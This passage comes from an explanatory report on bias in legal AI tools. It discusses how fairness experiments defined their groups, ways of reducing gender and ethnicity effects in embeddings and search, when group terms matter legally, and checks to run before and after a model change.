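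The experiment's main weakness is how it defined the groups. A case went into the gender group if it contained any of 40 keywords, including "he", "his" and "man" as well as "she", "her" and "woman", so 931 of the 1,000 test cases were in that group. The experiment compared them with the 69 cases that contained none of the keywords, so it can't show whether the penalty helped women or men. Many of the 69 may be about companies, which can complain about their property rights but not about torture, so differences in the kinds of case may explain much of the gap.

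The ethnicity result is better evidence, with 136 cases in one group and 864 in the other. But the keywords include "Christian", "race" and "minority", so a dispute about minority shareholders would count as a case about ethnicity. When the researchers replaced the keywords with software that recognises the names of groups, 59 cases counted, and the penalty still brought no consistent improvement.

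In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2024) avoided the keyword problem by grouping cases from the same court according to whether the defendant state was in Eastern Europe. They tried five ways of making the predictions fairer and, as El Kacemi and colleagues report, found no consistent improvement. FairLex's four training methods had not reliably closed the gaps either. In Brandl's study, however, the faithfulness of explanations hardly changed (77.0 to 78.8, compared with 77.4 for ordinary training; higher is better), so fairness training evidently need not damage explanations.

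### Changing the model

A developer who can't retrain an embedding model can replace it with one that is less sensitive to names and group terms. This means embedding the whole archive again and retraining every classifier that uses the embeddings. The new model may also be worse at finding relevant law.

Dutta's comparison of six models showed that the choice should depend on how far a swap moves documents in the ranking rather than on the gap in scores, and that the test needs an archive of realistic size.

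Some models are structured in a way that makes it possible to reduce the influence of gender directly. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, used a model that represents each word by several vectors, one for each aspect, or "sense", of the word. They compared pairs such as "he" and "she" and found the two senses in which the paired words' vectors differed most in direction. They then multiplied the vectors for those two senses by a number below 1 whenever the model scored a document.

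Halving the strength of the senses reduced the imbalance between male and female words in the top ten results from 0.064 to 0.053 (about 17%). Search quality fell slightly, from 0.402 to 0.395 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model is small, and the test used web passages and 1,765 queries that didn't mention gender. The measure would also need care in law, because if most reported traffic-stop cases involve male drivers, an accurate search will return more passages containing "he", and the measure would count that as bias.

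The setting is useful in a legal tool mainly because developers can change it without retraining the model. They could reduce the influence of gender on answers about search warrants and leave it unchanged for answers about maternity pay.

### Changing what the user sees

For the motion tool, the remedy that takes the least work may be to have a person read the doubtful orders. In the earlier example, a surname raised or lowered the log-odds of "granted" by 0.2. That could change the tool's answer only if the rest of the order contributed between −0.2 and 0.2. The final probability would then be between 40% and 60%, so a person who read every order in that range would catch all the answers that a surname could have reversed. If 5% of a court's 2,500 orders fell there, the person would read 125. The range depends on the size of the surname's effect, so the developer first needs to measure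 that effect with a swap test, and any retraining could change it.

The screen could also show how many outcomes the tool failed to find. A lawyer who saw "32%, with no outcome found for 400 of 2,500 motions" would have a reason to open some of the orders before advising a client to settle. Busy lawyers may still read only the percentage.

A search tool could run a query both with and without the group term, then take results from each list in turn. A precedent that "Hispanic" had pushed onto the second page could return to the first through the search without that word. But each search would fill only about half of the first page, so some useful cases would drop off it. This method also can't help when the descriptor that lowers the score is in the judgment, unless the developer embeds a second copy of the judgment with the descriptor removed.

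### When the group is part of the case

Removing group information does the most damage where the law refers to the group. If a developer removed gender from every passage's vector, pregnancy discrimination cases might become harder to distinguish from ordinary disputes about sick leave. Bolukbasi's method protects words that are gendered by definition, but someone has to decide whether "pregnant", "maternity" and "midwife" belong on the protected list. Individual words can't be protected this way when a single vector represents the whole passage.

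Among the legal vectors that Sevim and colleagues edited, the set trained on UK legislation associated "harassment" with women more strongly than any other crime word (0.18), and the projection removed this association. It might have reflected a stereotype of women as victims, or laws written in response to how often women are harassed. A developer might reasonably want to remove it from a tool that predicts criminal sentences, but removing it from a tool that searches for harassment claims could make relevant law harder to find.

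In domestic violence cases, a court may need to know that the victim was pregnant, or that her right to stay in the country depended on her husband. Software that replaced "pregnant" with "unwell" and deleted every reference to immigration would remove facts that help explain the danger she was in or why she did not leave. El Kacemi and colleagues point out that demographic terms in human rights judgments often work as legal concepts. "Refugee", for example, is a legal status that affects a person's rights.

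Researchers and auditors need group information too. *Gender Bias Detection in Court Decisions* (2024) describes a framework for finding gender bias in Brazilian judgments, which could detect little bias if the judgments had already been edited to be gender-neutral. An organisation that removes names from its documents should therefore keep the originals, with restricted access, so it can still compare results for different groups.

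Whether to remove words that indicate gender or ethnicity depends more on the task than on the word. A tool that records whether a judge granted a motion rarely needs anyone's gender or ethnicity, so removing both loses little useful information. Case search serves too many kinds of legal question for one rule, so it makes more sense to let lawyers choose for each query whether to remove this information.

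### Checks before and after a change

Before changing the model, the developer should choose the tests and decide on the smallest improvement worth having. Running the same tests on the original and changed models, with documents that weren't used to design the change, gives a fair comparison.

| Check | Record before the change | Warning sign afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap surnames or pronouns and run the whole tool | How often the answer or the first page changes | The effect shrinks by less than the chosen minimum |
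| Compare the tool with human readers on real documents | Each group's error rate | The gap narrows only because one group's results got worse |
| Run queries where the group matters legally | The leading cases that lawyers expect to see | Leading cases drop off the first page |
| Train a classifier to guess the group from the vectors | Its accuracy | Accuracy stays high, so later retraining could bring the bias back |
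| Hide all but the words that an explanation picks out | How far the prediction moves | It moves further than before |

The change can be acceptable even with a high score on the classifier check, because a tool for discrimination law needs vectors that contain group information. After a high score, though, the developer should repeat the swap test whenever someone trains a new classifier on those vectors.

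One run is not enough to show that a change involving training worked. In the LegalBERT experiment, the penalty looked promising with one seed. F1 rose by 0.014, and the ethnicity gap for the right to a fair trial fell from 0.319 to 0.260, a drop larger than the researchers' threshold. But over five runs, F1 fell slightly on average, and only one other run showed a clear change in that gap. Even five runs that all show a change in the same direction are not conclusive, since chance alone would produce that in about one in 16 experiments.

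Developers can also check the method by testing an arbitrary change of the same size. If they removed a gender direction from the vectors, they can remove a random direction from another copy. If they pushed word pairs apart, they can repeat the process with the pairs shuffled. If the arbitrary change improves the swap test results just as much, the original improvement had little to do with gender.

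The developer should keep the old version and repeat the checks after every update to the embedding model, the classifier or the rules for displaying results. A supplier's update can undo a fix even if the developer's own code stays the same.
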